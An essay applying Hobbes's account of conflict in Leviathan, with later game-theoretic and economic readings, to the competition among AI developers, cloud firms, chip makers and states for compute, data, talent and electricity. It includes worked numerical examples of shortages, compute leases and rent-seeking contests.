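# Competition for compute, talent, data and energy as a Hobbesian struggle for gain

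## Hobbes's claim and the four inputs of frontier AI

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes worked out how people would live without a government to argue that they need one. In Chapter 13, titled *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery* in the Standard Ebooks text, he explains why people fight. When two of them "desire the same thing, which nevertheless they cannot both enjoy, they become enemies".

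Many parties now want the same inputs for artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier models, the most capable AI models, require enormous numbers of computer chips, a great deal of electricity, large stores of training data and expert researchers, who are in short supply. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025), an article for the International Monetary Fund, describes a contest among countries and companies for energy, chips and minerals. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) uses the word "scramble". These descriptions do not establish whether the contestants are enemies in Hobbes's sense.

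### How two people become enemies

Hobbes begins with ability. He grants that some people are stronger or quicker than others, but argues that the differences are too small to let anyone claim a benefit that nobody else could claim as well. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. This rough equality of ability leads to equality of hope, so each person thinks he has a fair chance of getting what he is after. Hobbes then turns to two people who want the same thing. Neither has reason to give way, so they become enemies, and each tries "to destroy or subdue" the other. Their aim is mostly their own survival, and sometimes only their pleasure.

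Hobbes's argument depends heavily on hope. Someone who saw no chance of winning would have little reason to start a quarrel, so a large enough inequality would prevent one. Hobbes gives the example of a settler who plants, sows and builds on good land, where an invader has only one person's strength to fear. Others will probably come in a group and take the crop, and perhaps the settler's life or liberty too. Whoever takes the land then faces the same danger from the next group.

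Hobbes goes on to name three principal causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence (meaning distrust) and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain, distrust for safety, and glory for reputation, over what Hobbes calls trifles, such as a smile or a different opinion. The struggle for AI's inputs is mainly a matter of competition, since the parties want chips, power and people for what they can gain from them. Distrust also plays a part. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) notes that many governments worry about relying on foreign data centres, which leaves them open to espionage, sabotage and price rises.

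There is an argument for considering gain first. Pomona College's *The State of Nature*, a set of teaching notes on the chapter, models distrust as a prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Each of two people does best by striking while the other waits, second best if both wait, third best if both strike, and worst by waiting while the other strikes. Striking is the better choice whatever the other person does, so both strike, even though both would prefer peace. A government can prevent this by punishing whoever starts. But the notes also contain an objection to treating distrust as a separate cause: if nobody could gain from an attack, nobody would have much reason to fear one. If that is right, much of the fear in AI depends on whether one party can gain at another's expense.

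Hobbes also defined war more broadly than most people do. For him, it lasts as long as everyone can see the will to fight and has no assurance to the contrary. He compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. His example is kings, who keep forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in neighbouring countries even when no one is fighting. So the absence of violence between AI companies, or between the United States and China, does not by itself show that they are at peace in his sense.

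Another of Hobbes's observations counts against the comparison. In a state of war, he writes, there is no place for industry, "because the fruit thereof is uncertain". A data centre and its electricity supply can take years to complete, and companies would be unlikely to start building one if they expected a competitor to seize it. They are building quickly, which is some evidence that they trust the law to protect what they own.

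### What each input does

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a computer runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Engineers call each use of a trained model inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the work into six stages, from collecting data to updating a finished product, and each stage uses the inputs in different proportions.

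Sastry and colleagues count data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI, and add the people who produce and combine them. Algorithms, the procedures that turn data into a working model, come from researchers, so talent covers them. Chips also need electricity. The parties therefore have to bid for data, compute, talent and energy.

Compute means the chips, memory and data centres that train and run AI models, and the processing they deliver. The typical chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many calculations at once. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. Running a trained model to answer one user's question, known as inference, takes far less compute, but users ask so many questions that Sastry and colleagues attribute most AI compute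 to inference. Developers also need compute to test ideas, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of how AI might speed up its own development, notes that AI companies often give a large part of their compute to experiments.

"Scaling laws" help explain why developers keep seeking more compute. Researchers have found that a model's error falls smoothly, following a power law, as its size, training data and training compute grow. Each doubling of one cuts the error by roughly the same proportion, provided the others keep pace, so there is no obvious point at which a developer has enough compute.

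A model learns its patterns from training data. *The Weakest Link*, a paper by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how the kind of data differs between phases of training. Pre-training uses trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to give the model its general knowledge. Fine-tuning uses millions of chosen examples to teach it to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, uses millions of tasks with solutions, or simulated settings in which the model can practise. People write and label some of this data by hand, but developers increasingly generate part of it with algorithms or simulations.

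Researchers decide how to use compute, data and energy. The clearest example in Sastry and colleagues is the transformer, a network design from 2017 that most leading models still rely on. Its inventors had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers, so the improvement came from the idea. Talent also includes research engineers, who write the software that makes quick experiments possible, and data centre engineers, who keep thousands of chips working together.

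Electricity runs the chips and the cooling and networking around them. A full rack of a recent Nvidia system, with 72 GPUs, can draw up to 142 kilowatts. The IEA wrote in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that there is no AI without energy, "specifically electricity for data centres".

### Why a shortage of one input idles the others

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, hardware does not run without energy, there is nothing to train on without data, and nobody can build or improve an AI system without skilled people. The group concludes that an AI system is only as strong as its weakest input, which is probably too strict. Economists would say that the inputs are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the others are plentiful, but how strongly they depend on each other can vary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the strength of that dependence as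 what decides whether one scarce input holds up the rest. Better algorithms, for instance, may make a given stock of data go further, in which case a shortage of data would slow developers down without stopping them.

The dependence between chips and electricity is close to absolute, at least in the short run. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his problem was no longer the supply of chips but a lack of buildings with power to plug them into, Tom's Hardware reported. A year later journalists were writing about "dark GPUs", which Singh (2026), in *What are dark GPUs*, defines as chips that a company has bought but cannot switch on or fully use. Singh also recounts a Business Insider report that Amazon was storing some Nvidia equipment in warehouses until power became available. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* cautions that the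 report does not show that all the incoming equipment is idle. Amazon defended keeping finished hardware close to where it will be installed as good practice. Ordering early also secures a place in the queue for scarce chips.

Compute also attracts researchers. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2025 that having the most compute per researcher helped his company in "attracting the best people", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Sastry and colleagues write that universities' computing resources have fallen far behind those of industry, and that this is one reason many computer science professors have left for companies. A lead in one input can therefore make it easier to get another. Hobbes thought that power in general worked this way. In an earlier chapter of *Leviathan*, quoted in the Pomona notes, he compares it to a heavy body that moves faster the further it goes.

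### Who competes

Four kinds of party compete. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the best available level. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, are very large cloud companies that build their own data centres. Chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sell to both, and they need manufacturing capacity, which the IEA lists as now in short supply. States subsidise chip factories, pay for national computing centres and restrict what their companies may sell abroad.

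The same company often has more than one of these roles. Google trains frontier models, rents out data centres and designs its own chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data do not cover every owner. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute. Epoch AI names Google and Amazon as Anthropic's main suppliers, although Google's models compete directly with Anthropic's. This differs from Hobbes's example, in which the settler does not depend on the invader for his land.

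### Rival goods and zero-sum contests

Economists use two terms to make "cannot both enjoy" more exact. A good is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others. A sandwich is rival, while any number of cooks can follow the same recipe. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, as a cinema does by checking tickets at the door.

Compute is both rival and excludable. Sastry and colleagues note that a chip can do only so much work at a time, so one user's calculations displace another's, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect everyone else. Published data is neither, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost and the original owner cannot recall the copies. Data that a company keeps secret is excludable but not rival, because copying it doesn't use it up.

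A contest is zero-sum when one side's gain equals the other's loss, as in a bet between two friends on a coin toss. An interaction is positive-sum when it leaves the parties better off in total, as when a neighbour with too many eggs swaps some for another's spare tomatoes. The swap benefits both households even though the eggs are fully rival, since only one household can eat each of them.

The race for chips need not be zero-sum, although people often assume it must be because chips are scarce and rival. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to take all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a Tennessee data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. It belonged to Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which in February had bought xAI, the developer of a competing model called Grok. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* called the two companies "frenemies". xAI could not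 use a chip while Anthropic was using it. But Musk said that his company had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2, so the older chips were worth more to Anthropic than to their owner, and a rent between the two values would leave both better off. Anthropic's customers also benefited, as Tom's Hardware reported that the company doubled the five-hour usage limits on its programming tool, Claude Code, for all paid plans.

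Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes Musk as reserving the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison presumes that Musk would judge what counts as harm, and sees this as a new supply risk for Anthropic. A deal that benefits both companies may also hurt a third developer that wanted the same chips.

Whether both sides can gain also depends on what counts as gain. Both sides of the Colossus deal could come out ahead in money and computing power. But if they cared only about whose model ranks higher, no lease could help both, because one can rise past the other only by pushing it down. This would be true even of a non-rival input, which both could use at the same time.

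## Turning Hobbes's sentence into a test

A contest for chips or electricity may meet some of Hobbes's conditions and fail others, so it helps to ask about each one separately. Do the parties want the same thing? Can both enjoy it? Does each need it to survive, or merely want it? Is there a common power over them, Hobbes's term for an authority strong enough to secure possessions and enforce agreements? What means do they use to compete? The first two questions come from Hobbes's sentence, and the other three from the text around it.

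### Whether both want the same thing, and whether both can have it

Hobbes gave a slightly fuller version of the argument in an earlier book, *De Cive*, where he wrote that people most often want to hurt each other because many of them desire the same thing "at the same time". The timing matters because two developers who want to rent the same data centre, one this year and the other next year, are not yet in each other's way.

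Both parties also have to want the same thing. A developer that wants the newest chips for training and a company that can use older ones to answer users' questions are buying different goods, even if a newspaper would describe both as demand for compute. This is partly why the Colossus 1 lease was possible. The evidence is in the details of orders and contracts: which chips the buyer wants, where and by when, and whether it would accept a substitute if the price rose.

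On the second question, *De Cive* is more exact than *Leviathan*. Hobbes writes there that people very often want things that "they can neither enjoy in common, nor yet divide". He concludes that the strongest must have such a thing, and that only the sword can decide who is strongest. So both parties can enjoy a good if they can use it together, as any number of people can read a published text, or split it, as they might a sack of grain.

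Later in *Leviathan*, in chapter 15, Hobbes gives rules for goods that are hard to split. They belong to what he calls "laws of nature", meaning conclusions that reason reaches about how to stay alive. If people cannot divide a thing, they should use it in common, freely if there is plenty and otherwise in proportion to the number who have a right to it. If they cannot use it in common either, they should draw lots for the whole thing or for who goes first when they take turns. Hobbes counts being first to seize a thing as a natural kind of lot, so the first possessor may keep it.

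These rules leave few goods that two parties cannot both enjoy in some way. A good can be rival and still easy to divide, as a sandwich is. Compute is also easy to divide, because the owner of a data centre can rent out its chips in blocks or by the hour. A site with 100,000 chips can supply one developer that needs 60,000 and another that needs 30,000. If each needs 60,000 in the same month, the site cannot supply both unless one is willing to wait.

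The test therefore depends on the smallest amount each party can use, the total available, and how much each would lose by waiting. In *Hobbes and game theory revisited* (2011), the Hobbes scholar Daniel Eggers notes a similar limit on the original argument. He finds it hard to see which goods Hobbes could have had in mind unless a person needs all of the thing to stay alive for any length of time, or needs it for a family as well.

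### Whether the good is vital

Hobbes remarks that people fight mostly to stay alive and only sometimes for pleasure. Eggers works out from this three situations that a person without a government might be in. He may need something that nobody else is after, so there is no competition. He may compete for something he could live without. Or he and a rival may both need the same thing to live.

What happens next depends partly on what kind of people are involved. Hobbes says some would be glad to live "at ease within modest bounds", while others enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Eggers calls them moderates and dominators, terms he takes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka.

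Two people want a good that neither needs to survive. Each can give it up or try to take it, and if both try to take it, they fight. Moderates and dominators both most prefer to take the good unopposed. Their second choice is for both people to leave it alone, because it will still be there later. They differ over the two worst outcomes. A moderate would rather let the other person have the good than fight for it, and a dominator would rather fight.

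The table shows how each pair ranks the four outcomes, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The first person's rank comes first.

| Pair | Both try | Only the first tries | Only the second tries | Both give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominator and dominator | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Moderate and dominator | 4, 3 | 1, 4 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Moderate and moderate | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A dominator does better by trying, whatever the other person does. If the other tries too, a fight (3) is better than being the only one to give up (4). If the other gives up, taking the good (1) is better than leaving it (2). Two dominators therefore fight, although both would rather leave the good than fight, which makes this another prisoner's dilemma.

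A moderate who meets a dominator gives up. Two moderates are playing a game of chicken, in which each wants to take the good if the other will leave it, and to leave it if the other will take it. Eggers expects both to hold back, since a fight is the worst result for each. That may be too confident, because two moderates will fight if each guesses that the other will give way.

None of these contests is zero-sum. Moderates and dominators both prefer leaving the good alone to fighting over it, so the two sides can both gain by avoiding the fight.

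Suppose two travellers in a desert find one flask of water, and each needs all of it to reach the next well. Eggers reduces the possible results to certain survival, a chance of survival and certain death.

| | Second traveller tries | Second traveller gives up |
|---|---|---|
| **First traveller tries** | Each has a chance of survival | First survives, second dies |
| **First traveller gives up** | First dies, second survives | Both die |

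Giving up means death whatever the other traveller does, so both will try to take the flask, whether they are moderates or dominators. In the earlier cases they could keep the peace by leaving the good alone, but here that kills them both, and sharing doesn't help because half a flask saves nobody. They fight, and only one survives. Eggers concludes that only contests of this kind are zero-sum, with no cooperative option.

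The table as a whole is not zero-sum either, because both travellers die in the bottom right corner, and a zero-sum contest has no result that is worse for both sides than another. The contest becomes zero-sum once Eggers removes the option of giving up, arguing that people as Hobbes describes them cannot choose certain death. Most of the argument depends on that step. A party that can survive without the good is not in this kind of contest, however much it wants the good.

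Hobbes's argument does not require such contests to be common. Eggers argues that scarcity in particular places or periods is enough. People who know that a deadly shortage may come will try to build up goods and power in advance, so that they never depend on something another person holds. They may attack peaceful neighbours to do it, and then even moderates begin to act like dominators.

Pärtel Piirimäe, who also applies game theory to Hobbes, puts less weight on shortage. *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan* (Piirimäe, 2006) argues that Hobbes never implies there is too little to keep everyone alive, only too little to satisfy people who always want more power. Hobbes explains in chapter 11 of *Leviathan* that they want more because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what they have. On this reading, parties can compete fiercely even when all of them have plenty to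 live on. AI developers probably resemble these people more than the travellers, since under the scaling laws more compute keeps improving their models.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a good is vital, because Hobbes argues in *De Cive* that without a government each person judges what his own survival requires, and need only judge sincerely. A developer's statement that it must have more compute to survive is therefore weak evidence, especially if the developer is raising money. Better evidence is whether parties that went without the input closed, shrank or found something else to do. Hobbes also counts a little more than bare survival as vital, since he says in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* that people give up rights to secure both their lives and the means of living without becoming weary of life.

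Eggers draws no table for the case where a good is vital to one party and a luxury to the other. His preference orders suggest that the person who needs the good will always try to take it, while a moderate rival will give way and a dominator will fight. Hobbes blames a rival who won't give way. His fifth law of nature tells people to accommodate one another, and anyone who insists on keeping superfluous things that others need is "guilty of the war that thereupon is to follow".

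### Whether there is a common power

In chapter 13, Hobbes argues that shortage leads to fighting, and also that insecurity leads to shortage, since few people will sow what others may harvest. Eggers describes this as a circle. A local shortage leads to violence, which makes possessions less safe, so people produce less and shortages become more frequent. The circle can equally start with people who are too afraid to produce.

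A sovereign can reverse the process by defending owners against attackers who have no title to the goods. People then produce more, and shortages become rarer. Eggers uses this to answer the worry that a government would be useless if there were not enough to go round. A government can also improve how people distribute what there is.

If producers are holding back because they expect someone to seize the product, better protection would ease a shortage. If they are building as fast as they can and factories take years, the law already protects them as Hobbes wanted, and the shortage has some other cause. The second description fits AI data centres better, at least within a single country.

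A common power also makes promises reliable. Hobbes argues that when each side must trust the other to perform later, any reasonable suspicion voids the agreement unless some power can force both to keep it. He writes in chapter 17 that "covenants, without the sword, are but words." The rules for sharing and drawing lots have the same weakness, because everyone should want to follow them, but anyone who follows them alone makes himself "a prey to others".

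AI companies depend heavily on such promises, because they often agree to pay for capacity that a supplier has yet to build. The test should check whether contracts hold when the stronger side would profit from breaking them, and whether one court has authority over both sides. Two companies in the same country usually share a court, but two governments do not. Hobbes adds that ordinary people don't suffer the usual misery of war when kings arm against each other, because kings protect their subjects' industry. States can therefore compete without a common power over them while the companies inside each state still have one.

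### By what means they compete

In chapter 11, Hobbes writes that competition for riches, honour or power inclines people towards war, because a competitor gets what he wants by trying to "kill, subdue, supplant, or repel the other". In chapter 13 he mentions only destroying and subduing. Supplanting a rival means taking its place, and repelling one means keeping it away from the good, as the owner of a data centre does by refusing to rent to a rival.

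Outbidding is a form of supplanting, because the company that offers more takes the place another would have had in the seller's order book. It is mild, since the seller agrees to the sale and the losing bidder keeps its money. Hobbes did not object to high prices as such, since he held that the just value of a thing is whatever the parties to a contract are content to give for it.

Hobbes complicates this in chapter 6 by distinguishing two ways of being pained by a competitor's success. Someone who responds by improving his own abilities feels emulation, and someone who tries "to supplant or hinder a competitor" feels envy. Two companies could make the same bid for the same chips, one to use them and the other to keep them from its rival. Only the second bid fully matches what Hobbes meant by supplanting.

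One can sometimes tell the motives apart by asking whether the buyer uses what it bought, and whether it would have paid as much if no rival had wanted it. Idle chips alone would not prove envy because, as the reports of dark GPUs suggest, the buyer may lack the power to run them.

Hobbes thought that competition of any kind inclines people towards war, but people can compete without being at war. Two companies that bid against each other, and accept the result because the law protects the winner's purchase, are not trying to destroy or subdue each other. If one of them stole the chips, sabotaged the site or threatened the seller, they would be much closer to being enemies in Hobbes's sense.

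### The objection that pride matters more than goods

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh rejects the test's assumption so far that Hobbes's people fight mainly over things. Abizadeh (2011), in *Hobbes on the Causes of War*, argues that war arises mainly from disagreement, rather than from scarce resources or a ruthless drive to survive, because people are fearful and easily offended and take disagreement as a sign of contempt. The sovereign's main job is therefore to shape opinion by settling the meaning of disputed words, minimizing public disagreement and making people less concerned with glory. Abizadeh (2020), in *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes's Disagreement Theory of War*, adds that Hobbes held this view throughout his career, although he dropped an earlier argument that blamed war mainly on vain people who want to dominate others.

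Hobbes seems to have thought that quarrels over opinion were the fiercest and quarrels over goods the most common. In *De Cive* he writes that the contest of wits is the fiercest of all, because failing to agree with someone amounts to calling him mistaken, and that no wars are as bitter as those between sects of one religion or factions of one state. In the next article he says that people most often want to hurt each other because they desire the same thing and cannot divide it.

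Eggers takes nearly the opposite view to Abizadeh. He thinks competition for vital goods, and the fear that follows, are enough to produce a state of war, so that glory "aggravates conflict rather than initiates it". He also separates the glory of chapter 13, a reaction to being undervalued, from the dominator's active wish for superiority. Piirimäe's view is somewhere between the two. He thinks defending one's reputation is a sensible way to stay alive, because others are more likely to attack someone they think weak. Defending it also prevents the strong from subduing everyone without resistance, which would at least have ended the fighting.

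Eggers argues convincingly that a struggle over goods could cause a war without pride. That doesn't establish that most wars start that way, and Hobbes lists glory among the three principal causes of quarrel. So even if Eggers is right, Abizadeh may also be right about what usually sets people against each other.

If Abizadeh is right, the test becomes less useful for predicting hostility. Two parties could become enemies over a good they could easily divide, or over a public insult. More chips and power stations would not reconcile them, and a common power would have to do more than enforce contracts. A company that refused a profitable deal because it disliked the other side would support Abizadeh's view. The Colossus 1 lease is a small piece of evidence against it, since Musk's company rented its chips to a direct competitor.

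The test can accommodate part of the objection. In *The Natural Laws of Good Manners*, Mark identifies two ways in which glory causes conflict according to Hobbes. It makes people compete for recognition as better than others, and it makes them violently sensitive to insult. Two parties cannot both enjoy that kind of recognition, so the second question covers it. The test does not cover insults. There is also some doubt about whether organisations can take offence as people do. *Are Hobbesian States as Passionate as Hobbesian Individuals?* (2023) examines whether one can ascribe passions to states, and the same doubt applies to companies, although the people who run them can certainly feel slighted.

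Even on Abizadeh's reading, the test can answer the narrower question of whether a contest over AI's inputs is a Hobbesian struggle for gain. It cannot rule out that the same parties will come into conflict for other reasons.

### Two misuses of the test

A shortage alone does not show enmity. It means that buyers want more than sellers can supply at the going price, which suggests that several parties want the same thing and some will have to wait or take less. They may still be able to divide it, live without it or rely on the law to protect whoever gets it. Eggers's point about local scarcity does not change this, because he is writing about goods that people need to stay alive, in a place with no government, and a long waiting list for chips meets neither condition.

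It is also a mistake to treat a company's bankruptcy as death, although executives often talk about survival and a company that cannot get compute may well fail. The zero-sum contest depends on an outcome so bad that nobody could choose it, but companies do choose to leave markets, merge or sell themselves. When one fails, its staff find other jobs and another owner can run its chips. Shareholders generally lose no more than they invested.

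Hobbes gives reasons for keeping the two apart. He thinks no agreement can bind a person not to defend himself against force, which is why armed guards accompany even criminals who have consented to the law that condemns them. A company has no such right, and its managers have to hand over its property if a bankruptcy court orders them to. In chapter 16, Hobbes writes that things such as a hospital or a bridge can count as persons only "by fiction", with an overseer to act for them. A company is a person in much the same way. For the people behind it, losing a contest for chips is usually more like losing a good they could live without, although that does not stop a dominator from fighting for it.

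## Working out whether a contest is zero-sum

Numbers make it easier to judge whether two parties can both enjoy a good. The worked examples below use invented numbers to illustrate the reasoning, so they are no guide to actual prices or quantities.

### A shortage that lasts a year

Suppose two developers each want 60,000 chips, and chip makers can produce 100,000 this year. If one developer gets all 60,000, the other gets only 40,000, and every extra chip for one means one fewer for the other. If chip makers produce 160,000 next year, both developers can get all the chips they want.

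Supply elasticity is the percentage rise in the quantity supplied divided by the percentage rise in price, and it depends on the period over which it is measured. Suppose the shortage pushes the price of a chip up by 30%. The factories are already full, so they produce no more this year and the elasticity is zero. By next year the higher price has paid for new production lines and output is up by 60%, so the elasticity over the longer period is 2.

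While the supply of chips is fixed, a high bid only determines who gets them. Once supply can respond, the same bid also helps pay for capacity that the losing bidder can use later. The loser then gets chips a year late, which is much better than not getting them, although the delay could still do it serious harm if the first developer to finish a model keeps most of the customers.

The calculation assumes that each developer still wants 60,000 chips next year. If each wants 100,000 by then, the shortage doubles to 40,000 even though output has risen by 60%. The scaling laws give developers a reason to keep wanting more chips, so predicting whether a shortage will end requires forecasting demand as well as supply. Higher prices can also end a shortage before any new factory opens, because buyers with less profitable uses drop out.

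### A trade that leaves both sides better off

Counting chips doesn't measure how much they are worth to whoever holds them. Suppose a company has 30 idle units of computing capacity, each worth 2 to the company, perhaps as a reserve, and 10 to a rival developer that is short of capacity. Together the units are worth 60 to the company and 300 to the rival, so transferring them creates a gain of 240.

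At a rent of 6 per unit, the rival pays 180. The owner gives up something worth 60 to it, so it gains 120. The rival receives something worth 300 to it, so it also gains 120. The Colossus 1 lease seems to have worked in roughly this way. Any rent between 2 and 10 leaves both sides better off, but the rent determines how they share the gain.

| Rent per unit | Owner's gain | Rival's gain | Total gain |
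|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 210 | 240 |
| 6 | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| 9 | 210 | 30 | 240 |

Haggling over the rent is zero-sum because whatever one side gains, the other loses, but the deal as a whole is positive-sum no matter who haggles better. CORE Econ's *Sharing the economic benefits*, part of an economics textbook, attributes the split to bargaining power, which a change in the rules can shift. Its example is trade unions. Recent evidence suggests that wages are 10–20% higher in US households with union members than in those without.

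A positive-sum deal can still hurt someone outside it. Suppose a third developer values the same units at 8 each and would otherwise have rented them at 5. It misses out on a gain of 3 per unit, or 90 in all, unless someone compensates it. The three companies together are still better off when the units go to the developer that values them at 10, because that creates a total gain of 240, compared with 180 from renting them to the third developer.

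### Hobbes, Hume and Smith on trade

Hobbes knew that people can get what they lack without fighting for it. In chapter 24 of *Leviathan*, he observes that hardly any country produces everything it needs, but most produce more of something than they need. A country can make up for what it lacks "by exchange, or by just war, or by labour". He includes labour because "a man's labour also is a commodity", which people can exchange like anything else. He adds that some states with only enough land to live on have grown more powerful by carrying goods between other places and by making things out of imported materials. He thinks plenty depends almost entirely on how hard people work, so he does not regard the total as fixed.

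Hobbes thought that trade needs a sovereign. Without one, everything belongs to whoever can take it and keep it by force, which he calls "uncertainty". The sovereign creates property by law and decides what makes a contract valid. Hobbes also gives the sovereign control over where subjects may trade abroad and in what goods, because private traders looking for gain might supply an enemy with the means to hurt the country. A sale that benefits both buyer and seller may therefore still harm the seller's state.

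About a century later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Jealousy of Trade* that a rise in one nation's wealth usually makes its neighbours richer too. He was attacking the belief, common among trading states, that each could flourish only at its neighbours' expense. His reasons were that neighbours who produce nothing have nothing to offer in exchange, and that countries learn from each other. He claimed that every improvement in British farming and manufacturing over the previous two centuries came from imitating foreigners, and that competition with them keeps people industrious.

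Hume considers what happens when neighbours take up a country's main industry, as they might with English wool. He argues that a country that loses an industry despite its natural advantages should blame its own idleness or bad government. He adds that richer neighbours will buy more cloth from everyone, and that if demand does fall, the wool manufacturers can turn to linen, silk or iron. This is a good answer for the country as a whole in the long run, but Hume says little about the people who have to change trades.

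Hume makes an exception for the Dutch, who had little land and few goods of their own and lived as brokers and carriers for others. They had reason to fear that their neighbours would learn to do this work themselves, although he expected that to take generations. A company that buys chips from one firm and rents them to another is in a somewhat similar position, since its customers may eventually buy their own.

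Adam Smith (1776), in *Of Systems of Political Economy*, the fourth book of *The Wealth of Nations*, imagines England sending France tobacco worth £100,000 in England and receiving wine worth £110,000 in England. The exchange makes England £10,000 richer, and France gains too, though Smith does not expect the two countries always to gain equally. He complains that bad maxims had taught nations that "their interest consisted in beggaring all their neighbours". Merchants and manufacturers who wanted to keep out foreign competitors had spread this belief, and Smith thought them "by no means such fools as they who believed it". It is reasonable to suspect a similar motive when an AI company tells its government that a foreign rival's gain is the nation's loss.

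Smith calls a neighbouring nation's wealth "dangerous in war and politics" because it can pay for larger fleets and armies. He also admits that a rich manufacturer is a dangerous neighbour for others in the same line of business, though everyone else nearby benefits from his spending and low prices. Frontier developers are all in the same line of business, so Smith's argument is more encouraging for their customers and suppliers than for the developers.

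### Spending to win a fixed prize

Smith's manufacturers can all make a living if the market grows. But in some contests the prize stays the same however hard people compete for it, as when several companies want a licence that the government will give to only one. The economist Gordon Tullock devised a simple model of such contests. Each rival spends money that it won't get back if it loses, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A rival that spends 30 out of a total of 100 has a 30% chance.

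Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If each spends 25, each has an even chance, so its average gain is 50 minus 25, or 25. Neither can do better by changing its own spending alone. If one spends 35 while the other spends 25, its chance rises to about 58%, but its average gain falls to about 23. If it spends 15 instead, its chance falls to 37.5% and its average gain to 22.5.

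Both would be better off if each spent only 5, because their chances would still be even and each would keep 45 on average. But if one keeps to 5, the other can spend 17, win about 77% of the time and keep about 60 on average. The rivals therefore need somebody to enforce a truce, or some other reason to trust each other.

The same reasoning gives the general formula. Let V be the value of the prize, x the spending of one rival and Y the spending of all the others together. The rival's average profit is Vx/(x + Y) − x. It is highest when one more unit of spending adds one unit to the expected winnings, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. If n equal rivals all spend the same amount, Y is (n − 1)x. Solving for x shows that each rival spends (n − 1)V/n², for a total of (n − 1)V/n.

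| Number of rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Average profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 20 | 4.75 | 95 | 0.25 |

The prize is zero-sum, because one rival's chance of winning it rises only as the others' chances fall. The contest as a whole is negative-sum for the rivals. Two rivals who agreed to split the prize would have 100 between them, but competing leaves them with 50.

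How much of the prize the rivals use up depends on the cost of effort and the rules of the contest. The formula above assumes that each unit of effort costs the same. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the result for a contest in which each unit costs more than the last. If the cost rises with the square of effort, spending falls by half, to 25 with two rivals and 40 with five. *Search Contests* (2026) describes a contest in which each player can keep paying for another attempt and the best result wins. Total spending then equals the prize, and each player can expect to gain nothing.

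In a long race made up of many smaller battles, an early win, even an accidental one, can turn an even race into a lopsided one. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that the contestants' combined effort never uses up the full value of the prize, however long the race lasts.

Economists already apply this kind of model to AI. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, treats frontier developers as rivals for a commercial prize. The assumption that the size of the prize is fixed is doubtful. *Search Contests* acknowledges that it does not hold for AI laboratories, because a laboratory's earnings depend on the quality of its result and more than one can profit. The paper keeps the prize fixed only to isolate the effect of competition. If developers' spending also produces better models that people will pay more for, the table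 overstates the developers' losses.

The table also leaves out where the money goes. Suppose two developers spend the 50 in this way:

- They pay 20 in higher salaries to researchers who would have done the same work anyway, and in higher prices for chips that suppliers would have made anyway. This is a transfer, because the researchers and suppliers gain what the developers lose.
- They spend another 20 on building models that customers go on using. This takes up labour and electricity, but it produces something of value.
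- They spend the last 10 on lobbying against each other and on repeating experiments that the other has already run. This is waste.

The developers have still paid 50, but society has wasted only 10. One can sort real spending in this way by asking whether it would have been worthwhile without a rival, and whether it used up anything other people could have used. Higher salaries, for example, stop being a pure transfer if they draw engineers away from useful work elsewhere.

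### When nobody protects property

The rivals in Tullock's model buy a chance of winning and then accept the result. The calculations for trade and supply also assume that owners can keep what they have and buyers pay. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in *Economics of Conflict*, complain that economists have concentrated on exchanges in which everybody wins and neglected places without properly defined and enforced property rights, where conflict typically arises.

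Skaperdas (2005) writes in *Anarchy* that Jack Hirshleifer was the first economist in recent decades to argue that people who want to make a living must choose between producing things and taking what others have produced. Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples include international struggles over resources, Chicago gangs during Prohibition, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and animals that defend territory. In each case, contestants must divide their effort between using what they hold and fighting to keep it or get more.

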